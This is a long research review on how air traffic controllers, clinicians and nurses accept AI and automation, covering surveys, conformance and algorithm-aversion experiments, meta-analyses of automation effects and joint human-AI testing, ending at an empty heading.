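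Their written comments make the tipping point more precise. Respondents seemed comfortable with a machine that performs an action once the controller has accepted it, which is level 5 on the National Research Council's scale. Performing the action is the last of the four stages, so these controllers did not object to automation at a late stage, provided it waited for their consent. A designer who stopped at the stage of choosing an action to please them could be withholding help they would welcome.

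Opinions varied more on monitoring. One controller refused to become "a monitor over the system", while another asked only to be allowed to monitor. Many answered the open questions with "Don't know". Svensson and Rönnberg found no statistically significant differences between less and more experienced controllers, which is evidence against the idea that only older controllers resist. But 91 of the 113 respondents were at least 40 and only one was 30 or younger, so the survey provides little evidence about new recruits.

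A backup role would also complicate controllers' qualifications. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, point out that UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified in their sector. If an AI system ran the sector and the controller only supervised, somebody would have to decide whether supervising counted toward the 14 hours. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing some hands-on work.

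### Imagined roles across aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked 231 aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) averages their ratings of comfort, trust and acceptance into one score for each use, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores varied between uses, as six of the eight show.

| Imagined use of AI | Average rating |
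|---|---|
| Assigns airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Controls a sector's traffic while a human plans the flow in and out | 4.71 |
| Takes over and abandons a difficult landing | 4.46 |
| Assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
| Controls all traffic, then fails, and a controller must take over | 3.62 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with Bekier's tipping point. In this scenario the AI finds and resolves conflicts, which is the work that the 20 controllers most wanted to keep. Yet 61 per cent of those who answered were at least a bit comfortable with the arrangement, and only 20 per cent were uncomfortable. The respondents came from many parts of aviation and all had some connection with AI, so many were probably not being asked to give up their own decisions. The arrangement may also have appealed to them because the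 human keeps an active job as planner. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Respondents were also close to neutral about the AI that abandons a landing, even though it acts without waiting for the pilot. Their average rating for acceptance alone was 4.27, just above the midpoint of 4. This doesn't suggest that they firmly reject any machine that takes a decision away, although the average could also come from strong views on both sides.

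The 3.62 in the last row measures respondents' confidence in coping with an emergency, so it doesn't show whether operators dislike being the backup, and ranking it against their views of the other systems would be misleading. In that scenario, a controller in 2035 trains in a simulator every three months, but the AI needs human help only about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the AI during heavy traffic. Respondents rated whether they felt comfortable with their own skills, trusted those skills and felt ready to work without the AI. The result does support Bainbridge's concern about skill. Those who gave low ratings most often asked for regular manual practice.

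Berlenga also reports views on who should be responsible for an AI that works alongside a controller. Respondents placed responsibility first with the organisation that deploys it (34 per cent) and last with the human user (13 per cent). These responses fit the theory that operators object to being held responsible for decisions they do not control, but they don't show that settling who is responsible would make operators accept the system.

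### How clinicians divide the work

In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 radiologists in one Singapore department, each of whom had read at least 500 mammograms with AI assistance. Eleven favoured AI as a companion reader, whose findings the radiologist considers alongside their own. Seven supported using it to triage cases by urgency. Thirteen said that AI should not entirely replace human radiologists.

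Companion reading led triage by only four people, and familiarity may explain some of that lead because companion reading was the role they already knew. Saving work does not seem to be its whole attraction. Only seven of the 17 agreed that AI reduced their workload, so at least four people favoured the companion role without agreeing that it saved them work. One radiologist in the accompanying interviews described feeling obliged to investigate whatever the AI marked, including in images that had seemed normal.

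In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, radiologists likewise saw a role for AI in reading mammograms under human supervision. They also suggested using it for jobs outside diagnosis, such as collecting data and inviting women to screening.

Triage also scored low among doctors at a North Indian hospital. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Healthcare*, 70 of 116 doctors thought it likely or very likely that AI could be used to identify drug interactions, compared with 51 for diagnosis and only 30 for triage. The doctors were asked whether AI *could* be used, so their answers mix beliefs about its ability with willingness to use it. Triage determines who waits, and a mistake can take effect before any doctor has seen the patient. That could explain why doctors in both countries were cautious about it, although one radiologist in Singapore considered it the ideal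 use of AI if the suspicious cases went to a human first.

Clinicians make similar distinctions even within paperwork. *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI* compared low, medium and high automation of tasks such as summarising records and turning speech into text. Medium was the most popular level for every task, and perceived safety fell with each increase in automation. But only 30 to 35 per cent rated high automation as probably or definitely unsafe. Speech-to-text had both the most clinicians who favoured high automation and the most who rejected automation altogether, so even for a single clerical task, no division of work may suit everyone.

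Nurses in recent interviews wanted much the same thing as the controllers. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, nurses wanted AI to take over records and forms so that they could spend more time with patients and families. In *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, nurses thought AI suited standard, text-based, low-risk tasks better than hands-on procedures. One participant in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* described the preferred role for AI as "It helps, not decides".

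Newer systems make that boundary less clear. AI that can start and coordinate several tasks in a row could leave every medical decision to people and still determine which patient they see next. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished this kind of AI from ordinary decision support without being prompted. One nurse thought that automatic coordination would relieve staff of much organisational work, but still wanted to know what the system had done.

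### How far stated willingness predicts use

Controllers had little chance to answer from experience. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports that no operational system automated controllers' decisions when it appeared in January 2026. Their tools pointed out possible conflicts and predicted flight paths, but did not suggest what to do. Controllers answering the surveys therefore had to imagine the tool and their reaction to it. Two controllers who would agree about every actual system may answer the same question differently because one imagines a clumsy prototype and the other imagines a faultless one.

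Researchers can avoid some of this by waiting until a tool is in service. Pybus (2022), in *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, interviewed UK controllers after their employer introduced Time Based Separation, which spaces arriving aircraft by time instead of a fixed distance. Pybus stressed the emotional side of the change, which a rating of an imagined tool could easily miss. But the controllers had to use the system, so their use of it would not have shown whether they accepted it. Pybus was also a manager at the company, so some controllers may have spoken less freely.

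The samples may also be skewed, because most participants volunteered and people with strong opinions are more likely to do so. Several studies recruited only people with some connection to AI, which probably made the results more favourable to AI than a random sample would. AI has also improved greatly since some of the recent surveys were done. Singapore's radiologists completed theirs by January 2024, the same month in which EASA stopped collecting answers. Better systems could remove objections based on poor performance, but they might not remove objections to losing the decision.

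Operators also have an interest in the result. They may enjoy work that a machine could do more safely, and a profession that defines its most skilled task as uniquely human protects its own position. People outside the profession had a matching tipping point, which makes self-interest less convincing as a general explanation, but controllers still have a conflict of interest when they judge a particular machine. Employers and developers have interests too, and they usually choose which tools to offer.

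### What operators know that designers may not

In *Digitalisation*, Amaldi, Quercioli and Smoker call "resistance to change" a myth that helps to secure acceptance of automation from the people who must make it work. They argue that people distrust automation because it is badly tuned, gives too many false alarms and often fails to work as promised. The international federation of controllers' associations published their article, so its readers may have been sympathetic. The argument has some support from participants in the Swedish workshops, who said that false alerts could be frequent enough to numb them to warnings. One said of the automation, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work".

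If that is right, a designer who looks only at the results may overestimate the tool's reliability, because controllers correct its errors. Its true error rate becomes apparent when they have less time to do so.

Procter and Rouncefield observed how UK controllers make such corrections. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations call for a check, and they compare one tool's output with another's. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision. A written specification for a new system could easily omit these habits, because nobody designed them.

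Controllers can apply the same knowledge to AI. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), they watched two AI agents control simulated traffic while the display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent flagged the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The controllers dismissed this risk because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, which usually leaves plenty of time to act. The agent's caution was a specific error that its developers could investigate.

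The radiologists interviewed in Singapore also reported that the AI could not compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and that it flagged the effects of surgery or radiotherapy as possible cancer. Developers can check these complaints against stored images and may already have fixed some of them. Specific reports like these deserve more weight than the same people's forecasts of what machines will never do, because people learn a tool's faults by using it but gain no special knowledge of later tools.

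In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced controllers were more hesitant than students about AI-generated solutions. They said that the algorithms did not fully capture their own strategies, such as spreading delays and detours across several flights. This objection is hard to judge because the controllers may have noticed a real weakness, or they may have preferred their own way of working to an equally good one. Running the controllers' and the AI's solutions through the same simulated traffic would show whether the controllers' strategies produced fewer conflicts or shared the delays more fairly.

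## Experiments on when people accept automated help

Experimenters can change one thing about a machine, or about a person's experience of it, and see whether the person's response changes, whereas surveys record how people say they would respond. Bekier and Molesworth varied experience in their 2017 study, which found a lower tipping point after people had tried an automated aid. They trained the 40 participants on an air traffic control program and gave each of them two exercises, one with the aid and one without. They varied the order between participants so that practice alone could not explain the result.

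Trying a new system may not make operators more willing to accept it, although organisations often expect resistance to fade as the system becomes familiar. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers in which most people chose to rely on a forecasting algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to prefer a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. Anyone who had expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect would have been disappointed by its mistakes.

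A single exercise may give people enough time to notice a machine's faults but too little to learn when to rely on it. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) cites research on controllers who kept using a conflict warning tool despite a 45 per cent false alarm rate, because they checked its alerts against the raw data. Bekier and Molesworth's participants had no time to develop such habits. They had also only just learned to direct traffic, and may have wanted to keep doing it themselves. The drop was in their acceptance of higher levels of automation, so they may have been content with the aid they had tried and wary only of stronger ones.

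### Controllers who received their own solutions

Carl Westin, working with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, examined another possible reason that controllers reject a machine's advice, which is that the machine solves problems differently from them. Westin calls the match between the two ways of solving a problem strategic conformance. Earlier projects had tried to build software that resolved conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee a match. To avoid this problem, the researchers used no algorithm. They recorded controllers' own solutions and later presented them as the machine's.

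Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. They averaged two and a half years' experience, and three were trainees near the end of their training. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenes. The researchers had turned four scenes into 16 by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points, so each controller met the same conflict four times without knowing it. In the fourth week they worked through the same traffic again with advice on the screen. Half the advice repeated the controller's own approach to that conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. The researchers told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way.

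| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average agreement (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

If matching made no difference, a gap in acceptance this large would appear in only about one in 200 such experiments. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

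Safety probably does not explain the gap, because all the solutions were workable and came from the same group of controllers. A right turn behind the other aircraft could be unwelcome advice to one controller even though another had chosen it. The researchers did not pair the participants, and some solutions caused shorter detours than others, so the two sets of solutions may have differed somewhat in quality. Still, part of what looks like resistance to automation seems to be disagreement about method, which a more accurate machine might not resolve.

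The amount of traffic mattered about as much as the match. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin interprets this to mean that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. By contrast, in the older work Bainbridge cited, people overrode a computer more often when the load was heavy. If Westin is right, a rise in acceptance can be a sign that people are checking less.

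The experiment also varied who had the final say. One version of the machine acted only if the controller agreed, while the other acted after 15 seconds unless the controller objected. Acceptance did not differ, but this is poor evidence that controllers don't care who has the final say. The two versions behaved differently only if the 15 seconds ran out, and controllers usually answered within five or six.

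### Why a controller would reject their own solution

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 proposals that were based on their own earlier work. They might have been suspicious of machines, unable to see the reason for the advice on that display, or inconsistent from one week to the next. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examines all three possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training.

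To test for suspicion of automation, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the label could have made almost no difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two participants also said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. This is a problem for all research of this kind, because clicking "accept" does not always mean that a controller agrees with the advice.

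The trainees tried two displays of the manoeuvres available to an aircraft. They found one easier to understand but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not. This difference is in the same direction as the Irish result, but two proposals are too few to confirm it.

Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation for why controllers reject their own solutions. Each of the 14 controllers solved the same disguised conflict four times by hand. Seven always sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did both. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller can keep the same general approach but vary the details, and may reject a proposal based on their own solution from the previous month because it turns a different aircraft than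 they would now choose. Some may also have thought of a better solution in the meantime, so rejecting their own solution doesn't necessarily show that controllers are prejudiced against machines.

### Advice from a trained model

In a later project, the advice did come from AI. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable results from 32. The controllers received three kinds of advice. Personal advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, and group advice was based on those of all the participants. "Optimal" advice came from a model designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible and trained without any controller's solutions.

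The results were mixed. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice than with the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed more with the personal advice and often altered the optimal advice before using it. The target distance between the two aircraft seems to explain much of this. The optimal model's target was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better when the target was close to the margin they left themselves.

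The experiment still supports the idea of conformance, that people accept what resembles their own method, because controllers in the Italian scenario rated the optimal advice as more like their own preference than the advice meant to copy them. The personal models were weak because the researchers had only six recordings of each controller solving each conflict and had to build the models from whatever patterns they could find. This suggests that it is hard to learn someone's method from a practical amount of data.

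Explaining the advice did not make controllers accept more of it. At the highest of three levels of explanation, the screen showed the machine's target distance, and acceptance, if anything, tended to fall. Seeing that distance let controllers tell that they disagreed with it, which is arguably the purpose of an explanation.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, by contrast, 21 controllers and students were more willing to use the system when it showed its solution with a heat map of the alternatives it had explored than when it showed the solution alone. Recordings of brain activity also indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map. The two studies' findings are compatible, because someone can want a tool that explains itself and then use its explanations to reject particular proposals.

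### The cost of a machine that copies its user

An AI that perfectly copied the operator would be easy to accept but would contribute little except speed. It would repeat all of the operator's mistakes, whereas an AI with independent errors shared only 1.6 of the human's 8 mistakes in the earlier example of 100 unusual cases. It would also never disagree with the operator, who would then have no prompt to reconsider a decision.

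Advice tailored to individual controllers can also cause trouble between colleagues. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, and their training deliberately makes their methods similar so that each can follow what the other is doing. A machine that reinforced individual habits would work against this training. Westin also warns that a good match between the advice and a controller's own methods can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs.

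Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested using conformance to introduce automation. The machine would begin by solving conflicts much as the controller does, then gradually move toward better solutions as trust developed, in effect training its user. This might help a system through its first months. But the controller would have come to trust the machine while its solutions matched their own, and that experience is a poor guide to its advice once the solutions differ. The proposal also depends on the later solutions being better, which is hard to establish in conflict resolution because the shortest path is not always the best one.

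### Letting people adjust the result

Besides making advice copy the operator, designers can make it more acceptable by letting people change it slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict school students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model after learning that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not alter its forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could make changes also predicted more accurately on average, because more of them used the model.

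A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People wanted some control but did not noticeably care about having more. Even those who could change the forecasts by at most 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. In a third experiment, participants made one round of forecasts and learned how well they had done before choosing a method for the next. Those who had been free to modify the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the algorithm again. This result is relevant to the exposure experiment because it suggests that the effect of experience depends partly on what people are allowed to do with the machine.

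The finding has held up with other members of the public. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people recruited online, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust it, but showing them how it worked had no significant effect. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also replicated the original result, and found that letting people influence the algorithm's inputs helps less than letting them change its output.

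In six experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person, which is evidence against a general distrust of algorithms. The option to adjust a forecast matters most for people who know that the algorithm makes mistakes, which includes most trained operators.

None of this establishes the effect for trained operators. The controllers in Italy and Sweden could turn an aircraft a few degrees more or less than the machine proposed, and they often did. But all of them had this option, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted less advice without it. Experience might also change the effect. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, which draws on an experiment with corporate IT support workers, argues that experience makes people better at spotting wrong advice but also more averse to correct advice, so people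 with moderate experience may work best with an algorithm.

A small adjustment can also have larger consequences in the air than in a forecast. A 5-degree change in heading moves an aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles to one side over 40 nautical miles, and the required separation is 5 nautical miles. Designers could limit adjustments to those that keep the aircraft safely apart. They could also exploit the finding by offering a control that changes almost nothing, which would raise acceptance without giving the operator real authority.

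### Handing work over and taking it back

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the division of work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let people change it as they worked. They used a form of chess in which one partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other decides which move to make with it. Twenty-one members of a chess club each played a full game with an AI partner and chose which job to take before every move. The AI played at the level of an average club player and made humanlike mistakes, but the players did not know how strong it was.

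Players switched between naming the piece and choosing its move on 405 of 1,167 moves, or about a third. In interviews, they said they let the AI name the piece when they had too many options, especially in the opening. They named it themselves when a valuable piece was in danger, because this limited the damage the AI could do. One player restricted the AI for the rest of the game after one of its early moves lost a knight. Others tested the AI by giving it an easy decision. Under time pressure, one player let the AI name the piece because predicting its moves took too long, while another named the piece and let the AI move because that was quicker.

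The players' reasons only partly matched Fitts's rule. They considered who was better at a task, but they judged this from a handful of moves, and they also considered how much harm a mistake could do. Two players thought the AI played erratically because it was choosing bad moves on purpose. Controllers or pilots who could reassign work freely might change their opinion of a machine just as quickly and on as little evidence.

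Moves made after a switch were worse, losing an average of 0.79 pawns by a chess program's estimate, compared with 0.60 when players kept the same job. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, or they may have switched when they were already in difficulty. Their eyes moved over the board more widely before a switch, which suggests uncertainty, but a measure of how critical the position was did not differ significantly beforehand. The players chose when to switch, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment that made people switch at random moments could.

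### Stakes, time and reputation

The conformance and adjustment experiments identify causes. The Irish controllers faced the same conflicts with both kinds of advice, and the forecasters who could adjust the model were chosen at random. Differences in personality or attitudes to technology therefore cannot easily explain the results, although they can in a survey.

Controlling the conditions in these experiments made the situations artificial. The air traffic simulation in Ireland ran at four times normal speed, with no wind and every aircraft at the same height. No lives were at risk in it, and a forecaster who rejected a good model lost at most a few dollars. Higher stakes could make people check advice more carefully, or keep decisions that they would hand over in a game.

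The experiments' sessions were also spread over only a month, which is too short to show how the gap of 18 percentage points would change with longer use. Westin thinks conformance may matter mainly when a system is new, in which case the gap might shrink after a few months. It could also grow if controllers got tired of correcting advice that never suited them.

The participants also had little reason to worry about what an employer would think of their choices. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of workers who do have to worry, because their employer cannot observe their skill directly. If only highly skilled workers ever overrode the algorithm, an override would prove that a worker was skilled, so less skilled workers would have a reason to override it too. In the resulting equilibrium, workers override the algorithm even when they know it is more accurate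 than they are. They do so more often when the algorithm is less certain, because a wrong override then does less harm. These workers might accept the same advice in an anonymous experiment.

Employers can also create the opposite pressure. If a control centre records every rejected proposal and asks the controller to justify the rejection after an incident, accepting the advice becomes safer for the controller's career. Acceptance could then rise well above any rate measured in a laboratory, even if controllers' opinion of the machine has not improved.

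## Experiments on which division of work reduces error

Most controllers surveyed would accept a machine that proposes a turn, as long as they make the decision, but this doesn't show that the arrangement is safe. Experimenters can test its safety by giving people different amounts of automation and then making the machine fail. Their results suggest that the danger rises most sharply one step of automation before acceptance falls.

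### What more automation does to performance

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree, with doing the job by hand as rank 0. Every pair of versions within an experiment could be ranked.

They ranked the results in the same way, treating two versions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant. The correlation between the two rankings is +1 if a measure always rose with more automation, −1 if it always fell, and 0 if there was no consistent relation.

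| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the machine worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the machine broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation improved results while the machine worked, but it made people worse at taking over when the machine stopped. Onnasch and colleagues compared this to felling trees, because taller trees fall farther.

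The other effects are less certain. Workload fell in six of the 12 experiments but rose in two, and the overall trend narrowly missed statistical significance. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes mixed results, with partial automation leaving drivers with an unsuitable workload in some studies and much the same workload as manual driving in others. Situation awareness fell in five of Onnasch's 11 experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. The situation awareness measure also counted errors such as following wrong advice, so it overlaps with automation bias.

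The method probably understates some effects, because an experiment too small to detect a difference counts as evidence of no relation. One air traffic experiment scored zero on every measure. That could mean the degree of automation made no difference to its participants, or that the experiment had too few participants to detect a difference.

### Where the harm grows

Six of the experiments compared a machine that only gathers or analyses information with one that also helps choose the action. Among these, the correlation with routine performance was stronger, at +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure is less reliable than its size suggests, because only two of the six measured how well people did the job by hand after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

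They think this is because choosing an action keeps people informed. A controller who works out a turn has to consider where both aircraft are heading and what other traffic is nearby, while a controller can approve a turn suggested by the tool without considering either. If the tool then fails, the controller who worked out the turn already has most of the information needed to continue. Related memory research has found that people remember material better if they produced it themselves.

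In the example of the two converging aircraft, this boundary lies between the tool that warns of a conflict and the one that proposes a turn. Controllers' tipping point comes later, where the machine acts without their consent. Many would therefore welcome a tool that proposes turns, even though taking over from it is harder. They are satisfied if they keep the final decision, but they may not keep thinking through the problem themselves.

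Experiments with other tasks fit parts of this pattern. In Onnasch's analysis, an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robotic arm showed the largest benefit to routine performance and the largest drop in workload, but also the greatest loss of situation awareness. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots tracked worst when they did everything by hand. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release than when the computer did everything, so leaving them part of the job seems to have kept them more alert.

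Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brings benefits without drawbacks. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over manually is a serious concern. How serious it is depends partly on how often the machine fails. Suppose a tool that proposes turns prevents two more errors in every 10,000 conflicts than one that only warns, but when it fails, the chance of an error is 25 per cent instead of 5. The tool that proposes turns then reduces errors overall only if it fails in fewer than about one conflict in 1,000. A very reliable tool could easily fail less often than that, but reliability also gives operators less reason to watch it, so the 25 per cent might rise.

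Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and prefer to base design principles on observations of complex work. All but four of Onnasch's experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Expertise did not visibly change the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

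### People with AI compared with either alone

An operator can also make errors while the machine is working, by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) wrote the best-known summary of this problem, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

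On average, the human-AI combination did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is probably partly due to luck. This bias seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

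Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference. The design and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell whether to trust the AI or themselves, while people who could barely spot a fake review had no good basis for overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this as a general explanation, since a human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. They found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer.

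Whether to compare people using AI with people working alone or with the AI alone depends on who is allowed to make the decision. On hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, which made it well worth having if the law requires a person to decide. The AI alone was 4 percentage points more accurate than people using it, which matters if the employer may let the AI decide alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular job.

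All of these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. More tasks are probably now like the hotel reviews, where the AI is better alone and giving a human the final say tends to lower the score. But the figure of 0.54 may not apply to current systems, because a doctor can question a modern language model about its answer, and few participants in those experiments could do that.

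Two newer medical studies combined human and AI answers statistically instead of leaving a person to weigh them, and reached different results. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), nurses at six New York emergency departments predicted whether each arriving patient would need a hospital bed. Over nearly 47,000 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and a model 85.4 per cent, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the model's performance. The model may already have had most of the information the nurses used.

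By contrast, Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups combining people and AI models did better than either people or models alone. People and models tended to make different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Showing people the AI's answer first can lead them to make the same mistakes as the AI.

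### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

That appears to have happened in an experiment at Ohio State University. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested AI tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

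Each participant judged ten past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details in a chart. The experiment had four conditions:

- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
- notes from the AI marking the relevant data
- both the percentage and the notes

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

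A loss can exceed 100 per cent because performance is measured by how well people tell the two groups of patients apart. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern for emergency patients at 7 on average and for the others at 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent loss would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120 per cent loss would reverse it, so nurses would be more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

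Those figures are for the best and worst predictions. If the effect changed evenly in between, nurses would do somewhat worse with a prediction halfway along the range than with no AI, because the loss from the worst predictions is larger than the gain from the best. A mediocre tool could then do harm even if it never made a very bad prediction.

The participants and the AI had seemed complementary, because nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm got wrong. But once they saw its prediction, they made the same mistakes. Further analysis suggests that the participants could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong, rather than that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to it.

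The explanatory notes barely helped, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have had a weaker effect, and designers could test this.

The study provides limited evidence about hospitals. Most participants were students, and only 12 were licensed nurses, too few for firm conclusions about professionals. Participants also rated their concern about old cases on a screen. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test, though a nurse whose concern is too low has little reason to do so.

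### Testing people and AI together

The researchers conclude that organisations should test the operator and the AI together, including on cases where the AI is wrong. Their method for doing this, which they have been developing since 2020, is called Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases that the AI handles well, poorly and somewhere in between, give them to people like the intended users, and measure how well those people do with and without the AI.

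They want results reported separately for each kind of case, because an average can hide severe failures in a small share of cases. Suppose the AI in the nursing study gave its best predictions in nine cases out of ten and its worst in the tenth. If we take the midpoint of each reported range, nurses would do about 43 per cent better on average. A hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the tool without learning that in one case out of ten it leaves nurses unable to tell which patients are in danger.

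A joint evaluation of controllers and the tool that proposes turns to them could include conflicts where the proposed turn is the best one available, where it resolves the conflict but causes a long detour, and where it sends the aircraft toward a third aircraft. It could also include a conflict that the tool misses. If controllers catch the long detours but miss the third aircraft, the developers could show nearby traffic alongside each proposal and test again.

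The method makes rare errors easier to study, because testers can insert a mistake instead of waiting for one. It measures what people do when the AI fails, but not how often the AI will fail in service. An organisation needs to know both to estimate the risk. If the tool proposes a dangerous turn once in 100,000 conflicts and controllers approve 40 per cent of such turns, one dangerous turn will get through every 250,000 conflicts on average.

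Controllers may also do better in a test than at work. If three of the ten cases contain a mistake, they soon learn to look for mistakes, while a controller who has seen 5,000 good proposals in a row has learned not to. Testers could reduce this problem by placing a single failure late in a long session, but each participant would then provide only one useful observation. With 20 controllers, an observed approval rate of 40 per cent would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent.

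The developers of joint evaluation also acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They are building software to make it easier, so they have some interest in its adoption. They warn against only correcting the faults that a test reveals, because no test will find every fault. They think evaluations should also help operators recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

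### An AI that outscores doctors

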